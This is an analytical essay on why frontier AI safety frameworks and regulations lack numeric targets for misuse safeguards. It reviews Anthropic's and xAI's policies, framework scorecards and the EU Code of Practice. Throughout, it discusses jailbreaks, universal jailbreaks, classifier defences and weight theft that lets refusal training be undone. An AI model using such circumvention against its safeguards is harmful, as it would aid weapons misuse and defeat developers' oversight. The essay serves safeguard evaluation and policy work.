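# Why Frontier AI Safeguard Standards Lack Numeric Performance Targets, and What Such Targets Could Be

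## What is a safeguard tier, and what would a numeric target for one look like?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since September 2023 many of them have published safety frameworks: company policies that set out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for, and which protections it will add if a model turns out to have them. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve such frameworks. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models.)

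The frameworks describe the required protection almost entirely in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve and found that none gave a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasted this with aviation and nuclear power, where explicit numerical limits on risk are normal.

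Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form, in which a model with capability X requires mitigations Y, and the developer delays release or further development until they are in place. In its example, the capability is advising a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get hold of it.

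The "if" half of the promise is a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers stronger protection. The "then" half is a *safeguard tier*, a named level of protection that a developer says it applies to models that reach the threshold. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, the threshold CBRN-3 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing it triggers the tier ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

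Both halves are vaguely worded. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the biological thresholds set by members of that industry body and finds that all of them depend on help being "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which leaves each developer to judge how much help that is. The "then" half uses similarly vague words, such as "robust", and a claim to have reached a tier depends on what those words mean.

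### Asking the model, or stealing it

Someone who wants dangerous help from a model can ask for it or steal the model. *Deployment safeguards* are measures that stop users from getting such help by asking. *Security safeguards* are measures that stop outsiders or insiders from stealing or altering the model.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around the refusals. Many developers therefore add classifiers, separate AI systems that check the traffic between user and model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic. One classifier reads what the user types and can block it. The other scores the model's answer after each token (a word or a piece of one) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a set limit. Other deployment safeguards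 include monitoring accounts and restricting access to vetted users.

A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a domain despite its safeguards. It is more dangerous than a trick that extracts one forbidden answer, which does little for a novice who needs help with fifty steps. Sharma and colleagues reason that non-experts need a method that works reliably, because they cannot check scientific advice for themselves. The method must also work on nearly every question that comes up in the project and produce specific instructions where a textbook would give generalities. A universal jailbreak meets all these needs and in effect turns the guarded model into an unguarded one.

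Even perfect deployment safeguards do little if a criminal group can copy a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can run the model without the developer's classifiers and, as Karnofsky points out, can also undo its refusal training. Security safeguards are commonly measured by the *RAND security levels*, SL1 to SL5, which describe the class of attacker that a system holding model weights can withstand.

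### The five parts of a target

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has proposed a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and its first step is for the developer to state clearly what the safeguards must achieve. A developer could take that step like this:

> The model's deployment safeguards are robust to universal jailbreaks.

Or like this, with numbers invented for the purpose:

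> For six months after release, with all classifiers running on all public traffic, a team of three biology graduates has less than a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The team has jailbreaking experience, ordinary customer accounts, and a total of $10,000 and 100 hours of work. Independent tests support the 10% limit with 90% confidence.

The second version is a *quantitative performance target*, a number that a safeguard must reach, stated together with the attacker, the test conditions and the confidence required. It has five parts, and if any one is left out, the number no longer settles the question it was meant to settle.

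The *quantity measured* here is the chance that a team finds a universal jailbreak. A developer could instead pick the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in a defined test that get past the safeguards, or the *effort to jailbreak*, the working time that attackers of a stated skill need to find a universal jailbreak. Each quantity needs a scoring rule. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later study of the same kind of defence, red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) face eight target questions, and an answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of a model without safeguards. The result depends on the rule, as Sharma and colleagues showed when they scored one ten-question exercise in two ways. No participant got all ten questions answered at half the unguarded model's level of detail, and none got more than six answered at a level of detail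 similar to that model's.

The *attacker model* is the stated skill, money, time, access and number of attempts that the safeguard is meant to withstand. The number of attempts deserves more attention than it usually gets. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The word "robust" is therefore ambiguous unless the number of attempts is specified.

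The *bound* is the limit itself, 10% in the example. The *confidence required* is how strong the evidence for that limit must be, since testers see only a sample of possible attackers. If the true chance of success were exactly 10%, ten independent teams would all fail about 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that the target is met. Twenty-two teams would all fail slightly less than 10% of the time, so 22 is the smallest number of teams that could support the invented target at 90% confidence by all failing, provided that the teams resemble the attackers the target describes.

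The *period or conditions* specify when and where the claim holds. The number needs a date because it becomes less reliable as new attack techniques appear after release. Conditions include *coverage*, the share of a model's real traffic on which a safeguard is switched on. If a classifier runs on only half of the traffic, an attacker can use the other half, even if the classifier stops every attack in the traffic it checks.

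Stelling and colleagues give "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of what the frameworks lack. This is fair as shorthand, but it specifies only a quantity and a bound. A developer could meet it against a list of outdated attacks copied from the internet and still miss it badly against one patient expert.

### Outcomes, safeguards and process

A numeric target can also apply to the wrong thing. The invented target applies to the safeguard, but developers and regulators could equally set one for the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, or for the testing work.

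*Outcome numbers* limit the probability of harm in the world. They are based on a *risk tolerance*, the greatest probability of a given harm that a developer or society is prepared to accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) gives the example of a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The public has most reason to care about this kind of number, but it is very hard to check. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such thresholds measure risk directly but are difficult to apply reliably, because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Experience is also slow to correct these estimates, because even a true risk of 10% a year would produce no incident in nine years out of ten on average, and a risk of 1% would produce none in 99 years out of 100.

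*Safeguard numbers*, such as attack success rate and effort to jailbreak, describe how the protection performs under attack. In automated tests using jailbreaks held back from training, Sharma and colleagues found that a model with their improved classifiers refused over 95% of the attempts, against 14% for the model without them. Safeguard numbers can be measured directly, but linking them to harm requires a further argument. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to make that link for one model. It estimates that to keep expected harm under $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to roughly 1.5% of what open public access would bring, with a wide margin of error.

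*Process numbers* measure the effort put into testing, such as the hours of red teaming, the number of testers recruited, and the money offered. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants to attack a prototype, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and estimated that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on it.

The number of hours spent on red teaming doesn't by itself show how strong a safeguard is. One company might pay novices for 3,000 hours of aimless prompting. Another might hire experts who find a universal jailbreak on the first morning and spend the remaining time finding more. Both could truthfully report 3,000 hours of red teaming. The Anthropic exercise was informative because nobody met the criterion for a universal jailbreak, and the hours help a reader judge how much weight to give that result.

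Even then, the total can mislead. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, or about 12 hours for each person invited (more per participant if some never took part). Hundreds of short efforts are weak evidence about an attacker who works on the problem for 100 hours. Bengio and colleagues point out that failing to find a flaw does not show that the risk is low, and that what red-teamers find depends on who they are, what instructions they get, how many rounds they play and which tools the model can use. The hours also apply only to the prototype tested in the Anthropic exercise, which refused far more requests than later versions because its builders had put robustness first. The 95% figure comes from a later, more usable version that was tested against automated attacks. Together, the two results do not show that a system as usable as the later version would withstand the 3,000 hours of testing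 done on the prototype.

Campos and colleagues offer terms for pairing a danger with a defence. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, with a level that triggers action. A *key control indicator* (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, with a level it must reach. The two form an if-then pair, like a capability threshold and a safeguard tier, but both halves must be measurable. In their fictional example, the KRI level is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the KCI level is security level 3, which the developer must then maintain to stay within its risk tolerance. A KCI can thus be a grade where no continuous measure exists. For deployment safeguards, they suggest a score on a jailbreak test or the number of jailbroken interactions per month once the model is in use, though the monthly count can include only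 the jailbreaks the developer notices.

### What would show a claim to be false

A claim is *falsifiable*, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, if someone can name in advance a result that would show it to be false. Naming the result in advance is the most important part, because otherwise a developer that claims robust safeguards and then learns of a successful attack can always reply that the attacker was unusually gifted or that the leaked answers were not detailed enough to count. Either reply may be true, but an outsider learns nothing from a claim that fits every possible result.

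*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, requires evaluators to state what results would have significantly changed their conclusion. They earn full credit only if they also state whether they had registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. The standard covers dangerous abilities rather than safeguards, but the worry behind it, that people with something to lose will change the criteria after seeing the results, applies to safeguards at least as strongly.

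A claim in plain words can pass this test. Suppose a developer announces in May that a named outside team will attack its model for the first two weeks of June and that two named biologists will read the transcripts. The developer also commits to withdrawing its claim to the tier if both biologists judge that at least one answer would have helped a novice past a real obstacle. The announcement contains no success rate or confidence level, but everyone knows what result would disprove the claim. Karnofsky describes a similar arrangement, in which a dedicated team certifies the safeguards only if it has tried and failed to elicit the dangerous behaviour.

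A numeric claim can still be unfalsifiable. "Our safeguards block 99% of attacks" can't be tested until the developer says which attacks. Outsiders also need enough material to repeat or dispute the measurement. For a published summary claim that a model poses low risk, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the evaluation's scope and method, the raters' qualifications and the scoring criteria. A developer could set all of this out in, for example, a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

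With a numeric target, unlike a fixed verbal test, people can compare one model with the next, and a developer has to say how much failure it will accept. A numeric target also makes clear the difference between failing to prove a claim and refuting it. Take the invented target again, with 22 teams. If none succeeds, the evidence supports the claim. If five or more succeed, the claim is seriously in doubt, since a true chance of 10% or less would produce that result at most about 6% of the time. One to four successes would neither establish the claim nor refute it. The developer can remove this inconclusive range by declaring beforehand that a single success counts as failure. That rule is easy to enforce but harsh, because a safeguard that each team had only a 1% chance of beating would still fail about one time in five.

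## What do developers' frameworks promise about their safeguards?

Under most of the wording examined here, a developer could still claim to have kept its safeguard promise after a bad result, such as a stranger posting a working jailbreak online. Anthropic and xAI deserve the closest look because Anthropic has revised its promise repeatedly and logged the changes, while xAI published two numeric limits in 2025 and dropped both in 2026.

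### Anthropic: from lists of controls to a "strong argument"

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, listed specific controls required at its safety levels. It also contained numbers, and the ones the company later removed governed how it tested models for dangerous abilities, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Testers were to use 1% of compute for elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do) and to leave a sixfold buffer between the model and the danger threshold.

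In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general duty to match the effort of likely attackers. It also replaced the detailed safeguards with a description of the standard that safeguards had to meet, a change it called "more outcome-focused". Outcomes are the right thing to care about, but a list lets outsiders check, at least in principle, whether each control exists.

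Anthropic (2026) admits that, in its first year under the policy, it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and they probably did. They were recognisable as lapses only because the policy had specified an interval and a factor. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months and dropping the buffer, which its techniques could not estimate with confidence. Dropping a number that nobody can measure is reasonable, but it left outsiders with one fewer promise they could check.

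The same update described the safeguards that Anthropic was building for ASL-3. There were to be four layers:

- access controls that vary with the type of user
- classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model might scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one
- a procedure for detecting and patching new jailbreaks

Anthropic called the description "non-binding", and it covered only the design, so confirming that all four layers were running would not show how many attacks got past them.

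Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, required ASL-3 deployment safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". It divided this requirement into seven criteria. Several concerned work Anthropic had to do, such as mapping the likely threats, layering the defences and vetting the trusted users who get a less guarded model. The red-teaming criterion came closest to stating how strong the result had to be. It required Anthropic to demonstrate that threat actors with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to be able to "consistently" extract information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools.

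Suppose a hobbyist posts a universal jailbreak a month after release and Anthropic patches it two days later. Anthropic could say that two days of access is not consistent access, or that the answers did not greatly increase anybody's abilities. It could also point to a separate criterion on rapid remediation, which requires it to fix compromises "promptly enough" to prevent a meaningful increase in danger. A jailbreak would therefore violate the standard only if it stayed open for long enough, and Anthropic did not say how long that is.

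In a footnote, Anthropic declined to specify the hours of red-teaming, the testers' level of access or the pass-fail criteria, because a principled threshold would depend on how well it monitors the model and how fast it responds. Monitoring and response speed do matter. Ten jailbreaks a year that each stay open for two hours give attackers 20 hours of access, while a single jailbreak that stays open for a month gives them about 720. But this is a reason to set a target that combines frequency with duration, and Anthropic gave a number for neither.

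Anthropic set no limit for universal jailbreaks, even though they were central to its account of the threat. When it published version 2.2, it reasoned that the weapons risk at this tier came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access.

One of the seven criteria required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. Such a specification makes a claim refutable, and if Anthropic had published both the evidence and the range, outsiders could have held it to them. But the criterion did not require publication, and Anthropic, like every other developer that Stelling and colleagues assessed, put no figure on the risk it would accept.

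The policy's harshest commitment was that Anthropic would withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one if it could not show that its safeguards met the standard and had no adequate interim measures. But only Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) could decide whether the safeguards met the standard.

### What Anthropic promises now

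Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised the new version four times by July. In version 3.4, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

One of the recommendations concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A developer of such a model "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic thinks this will probably require a strong case that the safeguards are hard to get around "reliably, sustainably" by jailbreaking. It expects to meet the recommendation continuously, but adds that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". Because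 Anthropic states only an expectation, it will have made a wrong prediction, but not broken a promise, if someone defeats the safeguards.

In its own plan, Anthropic makes a firmer promise to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This sets a minimum and is the closest thing in the policy to a performance target for safeguards. An outsider could show that Anthropic had broken this promise by running the same attacks against the old and current classifiers and finding that the current ones let more through.

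That outsider would need access to the old classifiers, which Anthropic does not promise, and would have to know whether "initial" means the strict prototype or the more usable version that followed it. They would also need to know whether "as robust" refers to how the old classifiers performed at the time or how they would perform now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old classifiers stopped 95% of the attacks known in early 2025 but would stop only 70% of those known today. New classifiers that stop 80% of today's attacks would outperform the old ones today but fall short of the 95% the old ones achieved in early 2025. If Anthropic means how the old classifiers would perform now, the level of protection it promises will fall as attackers learn.

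For models that could help a well-funded team develop novel weapons, Anthropic's plan differs more from its recommendation. It recommends safeguards of "a higher standard", under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, but here it does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes, and it would use the model in place of a specialist of whom perhaps a few hundred exist. These details supply a good part of an attacker model, but a target would also need to state how much work the team puts in and how often it may be allowed to succeed.

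Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere in the same table. It will treat its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A doubled rate of AI progress would also count, provided that automation is a plausible main cause and the trend looks set to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, a year at the doubled rate would bring roughly an 81-fold gain, equal to two normal years of progress.

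Anthropic revised these definitions several times. In version 3.0, it described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. After readers asked for clearer language, Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1 it chose the first. In version 3.4, it added that the threshold is not crossed if automation only offsets a slowdown from other causes, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

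The episode illustrates an advantage of numeric safeguard targets: the claim was definite enough for people to see that it had two meanings, and Anthropic could then pick one, which nobody can do for the word "strong". An opponent of such targets could still take the episode as a warning, since Anthropic needed three wordings in five months for something it is unusually well placed to observe.

The most testable statement about jailbreaks in version 3.4 is part of Anthropic's plan for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic will develop its internal red-teaming until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws. If those outsiders kept finding serious jailbreaks that the internal team had missed, Anthropic would not have met this target. But the target measures the testers, and the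 internal team could meet it whether the safeguards were strong or weak.

Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes its lead is significant. If all the rivals with such models can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell. To show that Anthropic had broken either commitment, an outsider would first have to show what it knew about its rivals.

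Whether an argument is strong also depends on who judges it. Anthropic recognises that developers will disagree about what counts as good mitigation, and says that third parties should ultimately decide. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that discusses whether it believes it is meeting the recommended standards. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. Anthropic must keep its practice in line with what each report describes, or disclose noteworthy deviations. If Anthropic ever put a safeguard number in a report, this rule could hold the company to it.

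Outside checks are narrower. Anthropic must obtain an external review if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to assess its conclusions. About once a year, another third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but this review does not focus on "substantive outcomes". These rules make it much easier to establish that Anthropic published a report late than that its safeguards are weak.

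### xAI's two numbers

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) set two numeric limits as "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment, which Anthropic had declined to do. xAI's models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal test of biology and chemistry questions, built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They also had to show a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a published benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

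The first limit is a number for a deployment safeguard, but it is an incomplete target. It specifies a quantity and a bound, but no attacker. xAI did not say whether the restricted queries included jailbreak attempts or only plain requests. If they were all plain requests, a model that refused 96 out of 100 would pass, even if an untested universal jailbreak could make it answer every one.

Even for plain requests, how much protection the limit gives depends on whether rewording a question helps. If each rewording independently has a 5% chance of getting an answer, a user who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of getting one. If instead the same 5% of questions are always answered and the rest never are, rewording gains nothing, and a novice who needs help with fifty steps would get it for two or three. The limit allows both kinds of model, though their risks are very different.

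xAI also left out the number of queries. With 100 of them, four answers would satisfy the limit, yet a model with a true answer rate of 9% would do that well about one time in twenty. If testers wanted to support the limit with 95% confidence and saw no answers at all, they would need at least 59 restricted queries.

The honesty limit is much looser, since a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass. But because MASK is published, outsiders with access to the model could run the test and see whether xAI had breached the limit. They would need to know the set-up, because xAI uses a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) to tell it not to deceive. The biology and chemistry test was internal, so outsiders had to trust xAI that the model met that stricter limit.

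Most of the framework had no limits of this kind. xAI named four benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skill but did not state what score on any of them would require action. It relied on its basic refusal policy against cyberattacks, reasoning that its models remained less able than a human professional. It defined the harms it most wanted to prevent as events with more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but did not state what probability of such an event it would tolerate.

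Stelling and colleagues note that a published draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version of August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. The timing does not establish why xAI removed them.

On 30 December 2025 xAI reissued the document as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), with the wording of both limits unchanged. In this version, xAI reserved the possibility that, for some kinds of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. xAI could therefore have released a model that measurably failed to meet a limit the company had set in public.

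The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June 2026, omits both limits and gives no reason for removing them. It also omits the named benchmarks and the test built with SecureBio. xAI now commits to applying acceptance criteria to each risk, "incorporating a margin of security", and to reviewing "risk tiers" that it does not set out. The framework still refers to thresholds, so xAI may use numeric limits internally, but outsiders cannot know what they are.

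The new text is firmer in one respect. xAI says it will go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and it has committed to a full assessment at least once a year. But xAI makes that determination itself and gives outsiders no measurement to check it against. An answer rate of 1 in 10 on the internal test would have missed a published criterion in December, but would not have contradicted anything in the framework in July.

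When xAI removed the limits, it also described the danger in stronger terms than before, writing that frontier models connected to suitable software tools could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing exploits and running campaigns. The old limits covered biology, chemistry and honesty, so they would not have addressed this danger. The 1-in-20 limit was also not good evidence of safety. But xAI could have fixed much of this easily by stating whether the queries included jailbreaks, how many there were and who scored the answers, and by letting an outside laboratory run the test.

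### The other frameworks, scored on one scale

Like Anthropic and xAI, other developers commonly lack a usable number. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three headings, another did it for governance, and two more reviewed every score. A framework earns 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for only acknowledging it, 25% for partly addressing it and 100% for completely fulfilling it. Firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

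Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table gives eight developers' scores on the criteria most relevant to safeguard targets.

| Developer | Capability thresholds in numbers | Deployment safeguard targets in words | Deployment safeguard targets in numbers | Policy of halting if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
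| OpenAI | 25% | 75% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Magic | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

Ten of the twelve developers scored 0% on numeric targets for deployment safeguards, while Anthropic and OpenAI scored 10%, the mark for a bare acknowledgement. Developers scored somewhat higher on numeric capability thresholds, which Anthropic still includes in version 3.4 of its framework. Google DeepMind scored 50% on numeric targets for security safeguards, and no other developer scored above 10%.

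xAI's zero looks odd, because the final framework of August 2025 contained the 1-in-20 limit. A likely reason is that the criterion asks for a numeric safeguard target to match each capability threshold, and xAI had by then removed its specific capability thresholds. Its limit applied whatever the model could do.

OpenAI had the best targets expressed in words, but it also said it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which make a commitment hard to break because the company can revise it at will.

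Unlike OpenAI, Meta described its deployment safeguards poorly but made the clearest commitment to stop development if it could not adequately reduce the risk. However, it did not state what level of protection would be adequate, so nobody outside Meta can tell when it should stop.

Amazon described its safeguard targets about as well as Anthropic did, Magic less well, and Microsoft barely at all. Microsoft and Amazon received the highest score, 25%, for evidence that their deployment measures would suffice, while Magic scored 0%.

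No developer stated a quantitative risk tolerance. Some referred to "acceptable levels" of risk, and others left readers to infer their tolerance from their capability thresholds. All twelve also scored 0% for justifying any departure from the tolerances that other industries use. Without a stated tolerance, a developer also has no stated basis for choosing between a 1% and a 10% limit on jailbreaks.

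Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion. But the highest score for numeric deployment targets is only 10%. Developers could improve most parts of their frameworks by copying one another, but one of them would first have to develop better numeric deployment targets.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have limits. They measure whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good, and a company with strong safeguards but a terse document will score badly. The penalty for terseness matters little for the criterion on numeric targets, because outsiders cannot test a number that a developer keeps private. Scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI, which produced an earlier round of these ratings in 2024, had helped write the framework of G42, which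 came third. The scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, not its 2026 rewrite, and they do not cover xAI's June 2026 text.

Some figures differ between versions of the study. The highest score possible from adopting every best practice is 52% in one version and 54% in another, and OpenAI's governance score is 39% in one and 35% in the other. Differences of that size could change the order of developers with similar scores, but they are small compared with how far all these scores fall short of a complete set of numeric targets.

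Rankings change more when raters look beyond the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates Google DeepMind higher than Meta, and AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The latter two ratings also count things like safety research and published model reports, so they are probably better for judging how careful a company is, but they are less useful for finding out what it has committed to do.

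## What do laws and official standards ask for?

Governments have begun to make developers' safety frameworks legally enforceable, but they still let developers decide how strong the safeguards must be. California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, and European regulators can demand a detailed justification for releasing a model. Neither has set a numeric target that safeguards must meet. The experts who drafted the EU's code tried official performance indicators but later dropped them.

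### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating the thresholds at which severe risks from its models, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

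The companies choose the thresholds themselves. They agreed to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but they did not agree to express the thresholds in any particular unit. They also decide which mitigations are adequate. A company could therefore meet the terms of its promise with a framework that contains no numbers.

Governments planned to make part of this choice themselves. At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without mitigation, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have made companies easier to compare, but they would have covered only how dangerous the models were and not how well the safeguards had to work.

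Explicit numerical limits were still missing in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues reported that month that most risk management remained voluntary. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. These are the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they have met these requirements, though following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Independent experts wrote the Code, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its final Safety and Security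 chapter.

Developers who sign must define "systemic risk tiers". The name is confusing, because these tiers describe how dangerous a model is, so they are capability thresholds and not safeguard tiers. The developer must define each tier by what the model can do and make it "measurable", and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. (For less familiar risks, where tiers are unsuitable, the developer may use other criteria.)

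A measurable tier does not have to be numeric. A score of 60% on a set of virology questions would count as measurable, but a developer could argue that a verdict from a panel of virologists following a fixed procedure would too. In both cases, the developer chooses the measure and the level.

The Code requires the conditions that trigger safeguards to be measurable, but its duty on the deployment safeguards themselves is looser. They must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance against jailbreaking, but the Code does not require this robustness to be measurable. It lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as only one of eight examples of what a developer might use. A developer's framework need only give a "high-level description" of the mitigations each tier would require.

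Before releasing a model, the developer must judge whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has already written down and justified. It must add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that attackers will get around the safeguards. To use invented numbers, a developer that sets a tier at 60% on a test, but thinks its testing may understate the model's ability by 10 points, would act at 50%. Similarly, if 2% of attacks got through the safeguards in testing, the developer might plan for 6% after release. But the margin only has to be "appropriate", and a developer that has only described its safeguards as robust has no figure to add a margin to.

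A developer can also express the risk estimates behind the decision in words. It may rate a risk "moderate" or "critical", or pair a likelihood such as "unlikely" with a severity such as "high". It may also give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. A regulator could learn how much risk the developer had accepted only from this last format.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* supports the tiers in particular because they make companies decide in advance, rather than around the time of release, which capabilities would be unacceptable. The tiers do constrain companies, but a developer can still decide at release what "sufficiently robust" means for its safeguards.

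The reporting duties could do more to expose a weak safeguard. Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies the release and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to saying in advance what would disprove the developer's case. A developer could state a condition that can be tested, such as someone finding a universal jailbreak that stays open for more than a week, or one too vague to test, such as the safeguards becoming much less effective.

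The report must also compare the risk with and without safeguards and describe the safeguards' limitations. It must include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the public sees only a summary.

After release, the developer must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who runs the same requests on both can measure the effect of the safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

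For security, developers must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers they intend to withstand, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers they expect. This is the start of an attacker model, but developers do not have to state how much money or time those attackers have, or how likely they may be to succeed.

### How the EU's drafters dropped their indicators

The Code might have contained many more numbers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, attached "key performance indicators" to many of the duties and gave most of these indicators a target. The indicators were preliminary, and the drafters asked for comments on them. The table gives some examples.

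| What the indicator measured | Proposed target |
|---|---|
| Risks for which the developer compares danger with and without mitigations | 100% |
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that are state of the art | 80% |
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that someone has reproduced | 50% |
| Engineering hours spent drawing out the model's abilities for the highest-tier evaluations, relative to the largest internal non-safety project | 75% |
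| Research hours spent on exploratory safety work (larger companies) | 10% |
| Access points to unreleased weights that have the specified security controls | 100% |

Most of these numbers measure process. They could have shown that a developer had tested too little, but a developer with weak safeguards could still have met them all. Even the last one measures coverage, and a skilled attacker might defeat the specified controls even if every access point had them. Some targets would also have been hard to check. For example, an evaluation counted as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best, so the AI Office would have had to find out what most researchers thought.

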